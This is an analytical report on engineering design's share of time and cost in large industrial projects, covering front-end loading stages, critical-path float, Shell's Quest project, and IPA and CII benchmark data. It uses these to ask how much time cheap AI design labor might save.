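# How much of a megaproject's time and cost goes to engineering design

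## The phases of a large industrial project and how design time is counted

A megaproject is a construction project that costs roughly a billion dollars or more. In heavy industry, typical examples are refineries, offshore oil and gas platforms, and terminals that liquefy natural gas for shipping. Owners work on such a plant for years before construction starts. Engineers spend much of that time designing it, first in outline and later down to individual pipe supports, and they are usually still designing when the first steel goes up.

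If capable AI made design labor nearly free and nearly instant, projects would no longer spend months waiting for drawings, but they would still have to wait for factories to build compressors and regulators to consider permits. The effect is harder to judge in the many months when design overlaps with such work, because eliminating the design work might not move the finish date. Estimating the time saved therefore requires knowing what engineers do in each phase of a project and who is waiting for them.

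### From business idea to investment decision

Front-end loading (FEL) is the industry's name for all the work that defines a project before the decision to build. Companies usually split it into three stages. Each stage ends at a gate, where executives read a set of documents and decide whether to fund the next stage. *‘Enhanced front-end loading’ aims for assurance in project planning* (Westney and Dahl, 2019) traces the practice to 1986, when the Construction Industry Institute (CII), a research body at the University of Texas at Austin, argued that owners have the most influence over a project at its start.

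Shell Canada's Quest project is easy to follow because Shell reported its costs to the Alberta government every year. Quest captures about a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the hydrogen units of an oil-sands upgrader near Edmonton and pipes it to underground storage. IEAGHG, a research program linked to the International Energy Agency, reports in *The Shell Quest Carbon Capture and Storage Project* (2019) that Shell conceived the project in 2008 and began operating it in 2015. Quest cost around a billion Canadian dollars, which is small for a megaproject.

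FEL 1 is the business case. A business unit does the work under a project sponsor, who is accountable for it. Independent Project Analysis (IPA) is a consultancy that benchmarks capital projects, including engineering's share of their cost. IPA's *Defending the Front-End Loading (FEL) 1 Gate* lists four questions for this stage: what the opportunity is, how best to take it, whether the likely benefit justifies more work, and whether other projects deserve the money more. The gate documents are a charter, an economic model and a cost estimate, which at some companies may still be off by 50 percent in either direction. Approval releases money to study the options. Quest's business case depended on public funds. Shell applied to a new Alberta carbon capture program in March 2009, and the provincial and federal governments eventually covered about 64 percent of the cost.

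FEL 2 is scope selection, which many engineers call pre-FEED. The company's projects organization typically takes over at this stage, often with outside consultants. For Quest, a joint team from Shell and the engineering contractor Fluor compared chemical solvents, physical solvents, cryogenic separation and solid beds. The team weighed capital and operating cost, the space available around the existing units, and whether anyone had run the technology commercially. They chose a Shell amine solvent. On a gas liquefaction project, the sponsor records such choices in a design basis memorandum, along with the feed and product specifications, and the front-end designers start from it. Changing the technology after that point is very costly, according to *Project Management of the Large-Scale Liquefied Natural Gas Facilities*.

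FEL 3 includes front-end engineering design (FEED), which develops the design far enough to support a cost estimate and a construction contract. On large projects, the owner usually hires a specialist engineering firm to do it. The main product of FEED is a set of piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show the vessels, pipes, valves and instruments and how they connect. According to King's *Demystifying Engineering Projects Part 3*, FEED also produces data sheets for each piece of equipment and a cost estimate accurate to within 10 to 20 percent. CII surveyed 80 practitioners and found no widely accepted definition of FEED (Cabano 2017, *Front End Engineering Design Maturity and Accuracy Total Rating System (FEED MATRS)*). CII's own definition covers only the engineering documents, so it excludes the schedule, the procurement strategy and the plan for carrying out the project, which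 are also part of FEL 3.

Contractors bid on the finished FEED package, and the owners use it to make the final investment decision (FID), also called authorization or sanction, in which they commit the full funds to build. In refinery work, the bidding often takes more than six months, according to Khurshid's *Lifecycle of Projects in Refinery*.

Even when the design is complete, FID may have to wait for regulatory approval. Quest got its approval in July 2012, according to ReNew Canada's *Quest Carbon Capture and Storage Project*. This was later than Shell had planned, and it delayed FID. Shell did some low-risk site preparation in the meantime, but the construction schedule still slipped by several months and start-up by one quarter. Producing drawings faster would have reduced the delay only if the permit application had been waiting for them.

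### From investment decision to operation

Execution runs from FID to mechanical completion or start-up, depending on the definition. It consists of engineering, procurement and construction (EPC), overlapping activities that owners often buy under one contract. Fluor was the EPC contractor on Quest.

Detailed engineering turns the FEED package into the drawings and specifications used for purchasing, fabrication and construction. The contractor's designers do the work, and the owner's engineers review it. In CII's benchmarking program, whose terms appear in the University of Texas at Austin's *10-10 Glossary*, this phase begins when an engineering firm wins its contract and ends with the release of the last approved drawings and specifications. Each batch of drawings lets a fabrication shop or site crew start work, so construction rarely waits for the complete set.

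Procurement produces purchase orders and ends when the last piece of engineered equipment reaches the site. Some items, such as large compressors and pressure vessels, take many months to make, so owners order this long-lead equipment early, sometimes based on the FEED data sheets. After receiving the order, the equipment maker sends back vendor data, meaning the certified dimensions, loads and connections of the machine. The plant designers need these data to finish designing the foundations and piping around it, so they have to wait for the manufacturer however fast they work.

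Construction starts with piles or foundations and ends at mechanical completion. The owner and contractor walk through the plant, compare it with the approved drawings and list what is missing or wrong. Once the contractor has fixed the items that matter for safety and testing, commissioning can begin. The team flushes pipes, tests instruments, runs the pumps and then brings in feedstock. After a performance test, the owner accepts the plant and regular operation begins. These steps also overlapped on Quest, where crews began commissioning some units in 2014 while others did not reach mechanical completion until 2015.

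### Critical path and float

Overlap is the reason one cannot simply add up the months of design. A schedule with five tasks is enough to show it.

| Task | Can start after | Duration (months) | Earliest start and finish | Float (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end design | – | 10 | 0–10 | 0 |
| Detailed engineering | Front-end design | 14 | 10–24 | 2 |
| Compressor manufacture | Front-end design | 16 | 10–26 | 0 |
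| Site clearing and roads | Front-end design | 9 | 10–19 | 7 |
| Construction and commissioning | All of the above | 12 | 26–38 | 0 |

Three chains of tasks lead from start to finish. The one through site clearing takes 31 months, the one through detailed engineering takes 36, and the one through the compressor takes 38. The compressor chain is the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks, and it sets the earliest possible finish. GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, the US government auditor's guide to schedules, defines float as the time by which a task can slip before the finish date moves. Detailed engineering has two months of float here. The designers can take 16 months without delaying the plant's opening, but if they take 17, it opens a month late.

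Slip is the percentage by which the actual duration exceeds the planned one. A compressor that takes 20 months to arrive when the plan allowed 16 has a slip of 25 percent, and because its delivery has no float, the whole project finishes four months late.

The standard float calculation follows the dependencies between tasks and ignores limits on people, materials, space and money, as Planning Planet's *M07-7 Calculating Float and the Critical Path* explains. A task with two months of calculated float may have none if its engineers are busy on another job.

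### Three different shares

Engineering's share of a project can mean three things. The cost share is the fraction of the project's cost spent on engineering. The working share is the fraction of calendar time during which engineers are at work. The waiting share is the fraction of calendar time during which everything else is waiting for the engineers, and it is the share that matters for determining which months would drop out of the schedule.

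If the plant in the five-task schedule costs $1,000 million and design accounts for $120 million of that, design's cost share is 12 percent. Engineers are designing from month 0 to month 24 of the 38-month project, so the working share is 63 percent, or close to 100 percent if some of them stay on through construction to answer questions from the site. But design holds up the project only during the ten months of front-end design. After that, the holdup is the compressor. Without any design time, the plant would still take 28 months, so the waiting share is 10 months out of 38, or 26 percent.

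The waiting share can be much smaller than design's share of the critical path. If detailed engineering takes 18 months instead of 14, it outlasts the compressor and the project takes 40 months. Design is on the critical path for 28 of those months, or 70 percent. But a project with no design time would still need 28 months for the compressor and the construction, so the saving is only 12 months, or 30 percent. The saving is limited because the compressor becomes the bottleneck once detailed engineering takes less time than the compressor does.

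Quest's accounts give actual costs and some idea of the timing. The figures below, from Shell Canada's *Quest annual status report 2021*, cover only the capture unit and are in millions of Canadian dollars.

| | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEED and detailed engineering | 5.9 | 24.2 | 42.1 | 21.6 | 39.1 | 44.9 | 5.2 |
| Equipment | – | – | – | 34.1 | 62.7 | 11.4 | 2.6 |
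| Construction and commissioning | – | – | – | 50.0 | 120.5 | 148.7 | 53.7 |

Engineering comes to C$183 million out of C$667 million, a cost share of 27 percent. Shell spent money on it every year, and the most in 2014, which was also the peak year for construction. Payments can lag behind the work, so the engineers' own peak may have come somewhat earlier. Shell spent about 39 percent of the engineering money before 2012, the year construction began. That is high for front-end work, which Poddar, in *Systematic Engineering Drives EPC Project Success*, puts at 15 to 25 percent of total engineering effort. Shell reports front-end and detailed engineering on one line, so we can't tell whether Quest had an unusually large front end or its designers began detailed engineering before FID. We also can't calculate the waiting share from these accounts, because yearly spending shows that engineers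 were working but not whether anyone was held up by them.

### Why published figures disagree

Published figures for engineering's share of project cost vary widely. Poddar puts engineering at 10 to 20 percent of total installed cost (the full capital cost of the finished plant), procurement at 35 to 45 percent, and construction at 40 to 50 percent. Manca (2015), in *L8 Plant Economics*, reproduces a textbook range of 4 to 20 percent of fixed capital investment for engineering and supervision. Quest's share is above both ranges, which may be partly because its designers had to fit a first-of-its-kind unit into a working plant with little spare room. But much of the disagreement between published figures comes from differences in how costs are counted.

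The choice of which costs to include in the total can change a share by almost half. NETL (2021), the US National Energy Technology Laboratory, adds up the cost of a power plant in stages. If installed equipment, facilities and labor cost 100, the contractor's services add 15 to 20. With services at 20, a contingency of 15 percent brings the total to 138, and owner's costs of 20 percent, the high end of NETL's allowance, bring it to about 166. The services are then 20 percent of the installed cost, 14 percent of the total with contingency, or 12 percent of the total with owner's costs. Similarly, engineering for the whole Quest project, including pipeline and storage, is 28 percent of the C$929 million that Shell reported up to 2015, but 19 percent of the C$1.35 billion that IEAGHG quotes, which seems to include ten years of operation.

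Contract value is an even less stable denominator. Contractors who submit data to CII enter only the costs of their own scope, while owners enter the costs of the whole project, so a firm with a design-only contract would have an engineering share near 100 percent.

The sources also differ on what counts as engineering. NETL's contractor services combine detailed design with purchasing and site management, which makes them too high as a measure of design. They also exclude FEED and the owner's own engineers, which NETL counts as owner's costs, and this makes them too low. CII lists technology licensor costs under front-end planning, whereas NETL assumes that equipment prices include royalties. CII's total also includes the salaries of the owner's staff, and its phase definitions place project management in every phase from planning to start-up.

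Shares of time also depend on when a project is counted as starting and ending. In Khurshid's typical refinery project, feasibility takes 6 percent of the duration, concept design 6, FEED 12, tendering 13 and EPC 50. The remaining 13 percent is a year of warranty after the owner has accepted the plant. If the project is counted as ending at acceptance, the share of the three design stages before tendering rises from 24 to 28 percent.

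Changing the start of the measured period distorts the result more. An owner reporting to CII counts from the beginning of front-end planning, while an EPC contractor counts only the phases it worked on. In the five-task schedule, with FID at month 10, the owner counts 38 months, including 10 spent waiting for design. The contractor counts 28 months and a waiting share of zero, because detailed engineering had float throughout.

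## Independent Project Analysis: benchmarks for front-end and execution time

Shell's yearly reports to the Alberta government make Quest unusual. Most owners keep their projects' schedules and spending private, but many large owners share this data with IPA for benchmarking. IPA's averages are a better guide to what is typical than any single project, although only a few of the averages are public.

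### A private database and its index

Edward Merrow founded IPA in 1987 after working at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. His work there included a government contract to find out why projects of the time had turned out badly, according to Petroleum News. IPA records what an owner expected when it authorized a project and compares this with what happened.

IPA's *Our Databases* lists more than 23,000 projects worth $2.2 trillion in total, ranging from $100,000 to $40 billion. The average is just under $100 million, and at most one project in ten can have cost a billion dollars or more, since 2,200 such projects would account for the whole $2.2 trillion. Unless IPA says otherwise, its averages therefore mostly describe projects much smaller than a megaproject. Its analysts collect the data in face-to-face meetings with the owners' project teams and follow each project from development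 into early operation.

The FEL Index is IPA's score for how completely a team has defined its project. The fullest public description is in a Delft master's thesis by van der Weijde (2008), in *Front-End Loading in the Oil and Gas Industry*, who had access to Shell's project files. The index has three components:

| Component | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|
| Site factors | Equipment layout, soil data, environmental and safety requirements, local labor and materials |
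| Engineering definition | Feedstock and product properties, piping and instrumentation diagrams, specifications for major equipment, cost estimate, agreement of operations and maintenance staff |
| Project execution plan | Contracting strategy, team roles, integrated schedule, cost controls, plans for commissioning and start-up |

An IPA consultant leads a workshop with the team and then assigns a score from 3, for a fully defined project, to 9. In 2008, IPA labeled scores below 4.5 "best". IPA's newsletters give only the labels, which are now Best Practical, Good, Fair, Poor and Inadequate.

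The three components have equal weight, so engineering makes up only a third of the score. A team with perfect drawings can still get a mediocre rating if it has no soil data or hasn't decided how to contract the work. Very cheap design labor would directly improve one component. It might also help with the execution plan, much of which is desk work, but people would still have to drill boreholes and negotiate with contractors.

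IPA has not published the formula for the index, and its data are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether it matches similar projects fairly or see how widely results vary around an average. IPA also earns money from the practices its research recommends. *The Path to Better Site and Sustaining Capital Projects* (Marton, 2025) advises companies to check their front-end work with an assessment tool and suggests IPA's own. This is a reason to treat IPA's claims about the benefits of good definition more cautiously than its figures for average delay, though a consultancy that sells remedies also has some interest in reporting delays.

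### What it costs to define a project

Merrow (2011), in *Industrial Megaprojects*, estimates that thoroughly defining and planning a megaproject takes 3 to 5 percent of its eventual capital cost. The figure includes planning as well as engineering. Merrow thinks the owner should know the eventual cost fairly well after spending only about 1 percent. On a $5 billion plant, the owner would spend about $50 million to estimate the cost and another $100 million to $200 million to get the project ready for authorization.

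*Early planning, design, engineering are key to LNG project success* (2014), a report by a US federal office for Alaskan gas projects, gives about 5 percent as normal for megaprojects. It relies partly on Merrow, so it is not independent confirmation. For liquefied natural gas projects, it quotes a consultant to the Alaska Legislature who first put the share at 6 percent and later at "less than 10 percent". At Quest, Shell spent C$72 million engineering the capture unit before 2012. That was 11 percent of the unit's cost, well above Merrow's range, although some of it may have been detailed engineering.

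Site projects, which maintain or improve an existing plant, spend a larger share of total installed cost on definition. Marton finds that those with Good or Best Practical definition spent 8 to 9 percent. Those with worse definition spent about 3 percentage points less, but IPA rates them about 15 percent less cost-effective overall.

Van der Weijde's thesis examines Shell projects, but its range of 1 to 7 percent comes from a 2003 guide by a Dutch network of process-industry companies.

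The share falls as projects get bigger partly because much of the work doesn't grow in proportion to the budget. A small project needs a charter, a cost estimate, a schedule and a safety review, just as a large one does, although these should be easier to produce. Marton recommends using one work process for projects of every size, because teams that have a simpler process available find reasons to use it on complex projects too. Engineering effort also depends more on the number of items than on their size, so a pump that costs ten times as much needs roughly the same data sheet. A site project also has to connect to old equipment, and its engineers may spend weeks working out what is already there.

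A $50 million site project would spend $4.25 million on definition at a share of 8.5 percent, and a $5 billion megaproject would spend $200 million at 4 percent. The megaproject is 100 times as large but would spend only about 47 times as much. But these shares come from different samples and years, and Merrow's is a recommendation while Marton's is an observed average. Neither work plots the share against size within a single sample, though IPA has the data to do so. Projects of the same size can also need different amounts of front-end work. A copy of a plant that the company has already built several times needs less than a new design.

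Front-end work can take up a large part of a project's schedule even if it accounts for only a few percent of the cost, because front-end teams are small compared with construction crews and an owner can go for years without spending much.

### Percentages without months

In *4 Big Challenges for Project and Engineering Leaders to Solve*, IPA's chief executive, Mishra (2025), reports that the time from the start of FEL 2 to FID has grown by 15 percent since the pandemic for projects of the same complexity. Mishra doesn't say how long it took before. If it was two years, the increase would be about three and a half months.

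In the same newsletter issue as Marton's article, IPA's Aditya Munshi writes that large projects have also lost about 20 percent of their execution speed over two decades. If that is literally a loss of speed, a job that used to take 30 months would now take 37.5. If Munshi means that durations have grown by 20 percent, it would take 36.

Average slip has roughly doubled over the same period, to around 18 percent. The two trends together suggest that owners have lengthened their plans rather than simply become more optimistic. Suppose a project used to take 100 weeks with a slip of 9 percent. The plan must have allowed about 92 weeks. If the same project now takes 120 weeks with a slip of 18 percent, the plan allowed about 102. Owners would have added around ten weeks to the plan and still missed it by more than before.

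None of these newsletter articles gives an average duration in months for FEL 1, FEL 2, FEL 3 or execution. IPA's reports to its clients also rely on ratios. Van der Weijde lists three: a front-end duration index, an execution duration index and a cycle time index that covers both phases. Each divides the project's actual duration by the industry average for comparable projects. A score of 1.1 means a Shell project took 10 percent longer than that average, but an outsider who doesn't know the average can't convert the score into months.

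If IPA has released such averages, they are most likely in Merrow's books. IPA's *Industrial Megaprojects* page lists a second edition of the book from August 2024. Merrow also wrote a study of contract strategies using a proprietary database of over 1,100 major projects, according to IPA's *Resource Center*.

The introduction to Merrow's first edition contains one absolute figure. When executives demand a large cut in the cost estimate shortly before authorization, the team can achieve it honestly only by changing the scope of the plant. Merrow says this would take "another year or two" before the project was ready for authorization again. That is roughly how long it takes to redo much of a megaproject's definition, although Merrow doesn't separate the design work from the related meetings, quotations and approvals.

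### Does better definition save time?

If AI made design take almost no time or money, owners could either finish the front end sooner or spend the same time on it and start execution with a much better-defined project. The second option saves time only if poor definition causes delay.

IPA's most detailed public comparison is by Paul Barshop, in the same newsletter issue as Mishra's article. Barshop looked at 12 completed low-carbon projects that their owners had authorized between 2017 and 2022. The low-carbon field includes biofuels, hydrogen and carbon capture. He compared the 12 with 436 other projects of similar technical complexity that started and finished in the same period. The low-carbon projects cost about $100 million on average, and only one was a megaproject.

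The low-carbon teams planned to finish execution 14 percent faster than the industry average, even though their definition was Poor and that of the other group was Fair. Their schedules slipped by 46 percent, against 25 percent for the others. Barshop illustrates this with an industry average of 30 months, and it is easy to extend the example to the comparison group:

| | 12 low-carbon projects | 436 other projects |
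|---|---|---|
| Definition at FID | Poor | Fair |
| Planned execution (months, illustrative) | 25.8 | 30 |
| Schedule slip | 46% | 25% |
| Actual execution (months, calculated) | 37.7 | 37.5 |
| Cost growth | 31% | 0% |

The two groups took about the same time. Barshop writes that the low-carbon projects took 7 to 8 months longer than the industry average, which is right if the average is 30 months, but the other projects also overran those 30 months. If the low-carbon teams had planned for 30 months and taken the same 37.7, their slip would have been 26 percent, so almost all of the difference in slip comes from their shorter plan. This comparison is approximate because multiplying two averages doesn't give the exact average duration, and Barshop doesn't publish the actual durations.

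The comparison therefore provides no evidence that poor definition made execution longer, but it doesn't show that definition is irrelevant. Barshop blames government subsidies, some of which had completion deadlines while others went to whoever applied first. Such deadlines would lead owners to authorize projects early, with poor definition, and to push harder during execution. That extra effort, perhaps through overtime and extra crews, could have made up for time lost to poor definition. The 31 percent cost growth would fit this explanation, but it would also fit cost estimates that were too low from the beginning.

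In Barshop's account, teams typically discovered during detailed engineering that they had underestimated the scope. The extra engineering and purchasing then delayed construction and made the crews less productive. This is plausible, and Barshop gives reasons for ruling out the pandemic, unproven technology and project size as the main causes. But separating the effect of poor definition from that of deadline pressure would require comparing well and poorly defined projects with equally tight deadlines, and with 12 projects there would be very few in each group.

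Merrow describes a similarly rushed program that turned out much worse. An oil company's chief executive had told investors when a group of deepwater projects would start producing, so a vice president hired an inexperienced contractor to deliver them at 70 percent of the industry's average time and cost. The program overran by billions of dollars, and the largest project was four years late. Merrow concludes that schedule pressure ruins more megaprojects than any other single factor. Here too, the short schedule coincided with another problem, the choice of contractor.

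In IPA's broader statistics, well-defined projects do better. Van der Weijde quotes 2008 figures in which projects with the best FEL Index scores had no schedule deviation on average, while those rated Fair deviated by 15 percent. Major late design changes affected 40 percent of the best group and 80 percent of the Fair group. But a well-prepared team can also reduce its deviation by setting a more realistic schedule, which doesn't get the plant running any earlier.

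Van der Weijde's own analysis allows a partial check, since it looks at durations as well as schedule slip. It uses IPA's scores and outcome measurements for up to 44 Shell projects. A better FEL Index was correlated with more predictable costs and a longer front end, but had no significant correlation with schedule slip or with total cycle time, which runs from the start of project definition to steady operation.

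Van der Weijde infers that the projects made up the extra front-end time during execution. That may be true, but the lack of a correlation in such a small sample is weak evidence for it. More than 65 percent of the projects scored between 4 and 5, and fewer than 10 percent scored Fair or worse. With so few badly defined projects, even a strong effect on the schedule could have gone unnoticed.

Late design changes were more clearly linked to delay. The 64 percent of Shell projects that had them kept to their schedules less well. In its reviews, IPA traced some of the changes to poor definition and others to weak project teams, for instance when the plant's future operators had too little say in the design. Faster engineering would not have made up for the operators' missing input. The reviews also suggest that most late changes made the plant more valuable to the business, so a project without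 any would not necessarily be better.

Munshi says that the average FEL rating of large projects has stayed at Fair for more than a decade, so definition can hardly explain why they have become slower during that time. Munshi points to the weakest of the three components, the execution plan, and to a decline in other practices. Westney and Dahl fault the method itself, arguing that projects have not become more predictable despite the industry's large investment in front-end loading. They are consultants with an alternative to sell, but IPA's own figures on slip show the same trend.

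Good definition probably prevents some delays, mainly by reducing late changes, but the public data don't show how many months it saves. The Shell result suggests that better definition may take more front-end time. If much of that time is engineering labor, AI could remove the extra time and leave whatever benefit there is. Histories of single projects, such as the Norwegian offshore field Martin Linge, are better for showing how a gap in the design delays work on site.

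### Late engineering and the shortage of engineers

Mishra reports that after FID, engineering on onshore industrial projects slips by about 50 percent on average, and that a routine onshore project is 3 to 6 months late. Mishra doesn't say how much of the delay comes from engineering, but notes that drawings that arrive late and in the wrong order have major effects on construction.

The five-task schedule illustrates how the two figures could fit together. Detailed engineering was scheduled to take 14 months, with two months of float. If it slips by 50 percent, it takes 21 months and ends in month 31, five months after the compressor arrives. The slip alone makes the plant open five months late, which is within Mishra's range.

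However, equipment also takes longer to arrive. Mishra says that equipment with a lead time of 18 months before the pandemic now takes 24, and does not expect lead times to recover. The figure is anecdotal, but procurement was flagged as the major risk on more than 75 percent of the projects over $50 million that IPA examined in 2024.

Twenty-four months is a third longer than 18. If the compressor in the five-task schedule also takes a third longer, it arrives after 21.3 months instead of 16, slightly later than the delayed drawings. The plant then opens more than five months late even if the engineers finish on time.

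Mishra says that owners increasingly order equipment before the final investment decision (FID). The most valuable engineering hours are then those spent on data sheets for the machines that take longest to deliver, and speeding up the thousands of later drawings may matter much less.

IPA attributes late engineering to a shortage of experienced people. It regularly surveys more than 35 owners, the industrial companies that hire engineering contractors, and they blame engineering delays mainly on contractors having too few people available and on those people being inexperienced. The owners are judging their own contractors, so they may understate their share of the blame. Owners are short of people too, and two-thirds of the 25 industrial firms in a 2024 study considered themselves understaffed. Both owners and contractors have senior staff and beginners but few people in mid-career to train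 the beginners, and owners worsen the contractors' shortage by hiring away their staff.

Munshi also gives evidence that doesn't depend on opinions. IPA classifies a project as resource-limited if, for example, it is understaffed, lacks a key function or has an inexperienced project manager and engineering lead. When key people leave such a project, cost growth rises by 24 percent and schedule slip by more than 16 percent. On projects with enough resources, turnover is associated with cost growth of about 8 percent and no difference in slip. This pattern is consistent with spare capacity protecting the schedule, although resource-limited projects may also differ from the others in ways besides staffing.

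Capable AI could reduce this kind of delay. Mishra's short-term remedy is to assign more engineers to monitor the design's progress and check its quality, tasks that consist largely of reading and comparing documents. An AI system that could do this reliably would ease the shortage without waiting a decade for beginners to gain experience. It would also need good judgment, because the complaint is that engineers are inexperienced as well as too few.

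In van der Weijde's Shell data, projects with higher team development scores had more predictable costs but took longer overall. Van der Weijde suggests that getting people from many departments to agree on one solution takes time. Producing drawings faster may not shorten that process much.

### Waiting for approval

Some front-end delays have little to do with the speed of design. IPA's *Portfolio Level Analysis of Site-Based Development Phase Delays* describes a client whose site projects kept missing their front-end deadlines. IPA examined 20 of these projects and found poor planning, restrictions on placing orders, slow replacement of departed staff, and late approvals. More design capacity might have helped fill the vacancies, but it would not have changed the rules for placing orders.

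Munshi reports that in 2024, teams postponed about 30 percent of the interviews that IPA had scheduled to assess whether projects were ready for execution, some by a few weeks and some indefinitely. In some cases FEED was taking longer than expected or the team wasn't ready. In others the cost estimate had come back too high, or the project no longer made economic sense. AI could speed up FEED and produce a high cost estimate sooner, but it would not make the project affordable.

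A project may still have to wait for funding after its front-end package is finished. IPA's *Sustaining Capital Project Sanction / Authorization Duration* reports on a joint study of how long companies take to approve funds for projects at existing plants. Most projects waited longer than planned for full funding. While waiting, they could lose staff to other projects or have to pay for temporary funding. The wait depended partly on who had to approve the money, since site managers can approve only small sums and large ones may have to go to the board. IPA says that a company whose sites can approve up to $5 million may notice a suspicious number of projects estimated at $4.95 million.

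The study produced norms for how long projects wait for approval, but IPA's public summary doesn't include them, and approval may work quite differently for a megaproject. Very poorly defined projects waited longer, which IPA considers rational because executives should hesitate over them. Better design could shorten those waits, but it would help less with delays caused by a full board agenda or an annual budget that has run out.

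The longest waits may be for a business agreement. Merrow describes a European company that was developing a project of about $7 billion in the Middle East, where a local partner was to supply the feedstock at a discount. The company spent more than $250 million, about 3.6 percent of the project's cost, and invited contractors to bid while negotiations over the discount made no progress. The partner had been stalling because it had no feedstock to sell, so when the board finally insisted on a deal, none came and the company had to cancel the project.

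## Construction Industry Institute: which tasks fill the front-end months

IPA's public figures indicate that front-end work has become slower, but not how teams spend that time. The Construction Industry Institute (CII) has published more about this. Its research teams combine academics with staff from its members, which are owners, such as Cargill and General Motors, and contractors, such as CH2M Hill. CII's *Assessment of Effective Front End Planning Processes* (2013) reports that nine of these teams had researched the front end since 1991 and had studied 1,081 projects. The average project cost about $90 million.

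CII promotes front-end planning as a best practice, so it is no more neutral than IPA about whether the practice works. But some of its studies are easier to check because they include the questionnaire and raw answers.

### A survey of 33 activities

The most detailed account of front-end work is George's (2007) doctoral dissertation at Clemson University, *Information Flow to Support Front End Planning*. George worked with a CII team that included twelve practitioners. They divided the front end into 33 activities, starting with the business objectives and ending with a preliminary plan for executing the project, and diagrammed the tasks within each one. To complete the preliminary cost estimate, for example, a team writes specifications, asks suppliers for prices, estimates labor hours and sets a contingency. The activities cover all three FEL stages and include choosing an EPC contractor,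 which many owners leave until FEED is finished.

Starting in November 2005, the team sent questionnaires to project managers. For each activity, the managers estimated the elapsed days, the owner's labor hours and the hours worked by outside firms. They also rated how well the activity had gone, how complex it was, how efficiently people had done it, and whether the necessary information had been available.

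George analyzed 51 projects with a combined cost of more than $2.9 billion, an average of about $58 million. The most common size was $10 million to $50 million, and none of the projects that reported a cost reached $1 billion. About 72 percent were industrial or manufacturing projects, and roughly half were renovation or maintenance work.

To compare projects of different sizes, George divided the days for each activity by the sum of the days for all activities on the same project. The first project in the dissertation's appendix spent 90 days on preliminary design criteria and process diagrams, which is 7.8 percent of its 1,153-day sum. George did the same with labor hours.

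The method removes the effect of project size, but it also removes the total, so the percentages can't show whether one project's front end took longer than another's. The days spent on each activity also don't add up to the length of the front end, because many activities overlap. On the fifth project, the sum is 5,640 days, or more than 15 years. George's percentages are shares of this sum, not of calendar time.

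The underlying numbers are also rough, because companies had not recorded their time under these 33 headings and managers had to fit it to the list from memory. Some of the reported hours are implausibly low. One manager reported that the preliminary design criteria and diagrams took 90 days but only 14 hours of labor, and another reported 360 days and 37 hours. No manager gave any data for the last activity, the security and secrecy agreement, which the first version of the questionnaire had omitted by mistake.

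### Comparing more and less successful projects

George sorted the projects three ways, by whether the managers agreed that the project had met its business goals, that it had satisfied its objectives, and that its front-end planning had been effective and efficient. Neutral answers counted as less successful. For a fourth comparison, George sorted the answers for each activity by whether the information for it had been readily available. The answers are all opinions, mostly from people judging their own projects, and far more reported success than failure.

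The clearest difference was in the preliminary execution plan. Projects with an effective front end spent 3.7 percent of their activity-days on it, against 2.0 percent for the others. The plan also took up about twice the share of the owner's hours and of outside firms' hours. Projects with an effective front end also spent a larger share of their activity-days on public relations, 3.4 percent against 1.0 percent. George's activity-day comparisons covered 25 projects with an effective front end and 9 others.

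The normalized data don't support George's conclusion that successful projects spent more time and resources on the front end, which the Construction Industry Institute repeats in its summary of the study, *Information Flow to Support Front End Planning* (2007). Each project's shares add up to 100 percent, so a project that spends a larger share on its execution plan must spend a smaller share on something else. For instance, the successful projects spent a smaller share of their days defining business objectives (4.4 percent against 6.3), although the difference was not statistically significant.

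Chance could also explain many of the differences. The design has 33 activities, three measures and four ways of sorting, which implies 396 comparisons. At George's 5 percent significance level, about 20 of them would look significant even if the groups did not differ. The dissertation's tables list 28 significant differences. George counts only 132 comparisons and so expects seven false results. The evidence is somewhat better for the sorting by front-end effectiveness, which produced 12 significant differences where chance would produce about five.

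George also found 52 associations between success and the managers' ratings of individual activities, again with about 20 expected by chance. Fifteen of them linked an efficient front end to efficient activities within it. These 15 may only reflect that managers who rated the front end highly also tended to rate its activities highly.

### Four kinds of work

The study is more useful for showing how the front end divides into types of work, because that breakdown doesn't depend on who counted as successful. The effect of cheap design labor depends on how much of the work a team can do at a desk and how much requires something from outside.

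The grouping below is this reference's own, based on George's task diagrams. An activity counts as calculation and drafting if a team could do most of its tasks with documents the team already has or can look up. An activity that depends on a site survey or on answers from another firm goes in the group for that dependency, even if it also includes desk work. The last group contains activities whose main product is a choice or an agreement. The numbers in parentheses are George's average percentages of activity-days for projects with an effective front end.

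| Kind of work | Activities |
|---|---|
| Calculation and drafting | Preliminary design criteria and diagrams (6.1), project scope (4.7), process and facility planning (3.9), master schedule (3.7), execution plan (3.7), start-up requirements (3.1), quality and safety (3.0), utilities and offsite scope (2.9), bid package scope (2.8), regulatory issues (2.8), certification and testing procedures (2.5), work breakdown structure (2.5), risk analysis (2.2), start-up plan (1.8) |
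| Collecting physical data | Site plan (4.4), environmental scope (2.5) |
| Information or prices from other firms | Preliminary cost estimates (6.2), technical surveys and process analysis (4.0), market research (2.9), raw material sourcing (2.5), license agreements (2.1), review of possible contractors (1.8), contractor selection (1.3) |
| Deciding or agreeing | Funding plan (5.4), business objectives (4.4), project alternatives (4.3), public image (3.4), contract strategy (3.2), labor plan (2.4), final choice of alternative (2.3), project organization (1.4), refined public relations plan (1.4), security and secrecy agreement (no data) |

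The technical surveys are in the third group because, in George's diagram, they consist mainly of requesting drawings and specifications from whoever holds them, which may be another department of the same company.

George's averages don't add up to exactly 100 percent, so the group totals below are rescaled.

| Kind of work | Activity-days, effective front end | Activity-days, less effective front end | Owner's labor hours, effective front end |
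|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation and drafting | 45% | 44% | 44% |
| Collecting physical data | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| Information or prices from other firms | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| Deciding or agreeing | 28% | 29% | 28% |

The two groups of projects divided their days almost the same way. The table omits outside firms' hours because many projects reported them for only a few activities. The averages for those hours add up to 147 percent, too far from 100 to rescale with any confidence.

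The share for calculation and drafting depends on some debatable classifications. Regulatory issues, quality and safety, utilities, and testing procedures all involve some contact with outsiders or agreement between participants. Moving these four to other categories would reduce the share to 34 percent. Counting the cost estimates, project alternatives, market research and labor plan as calculation and drafting would raise it to 61 percent. The share varies about as much between individual projects. In the first ten projects in George's appendix, it ranges from 35 to 65 percent of the activity-days, with a median of 48 percent.

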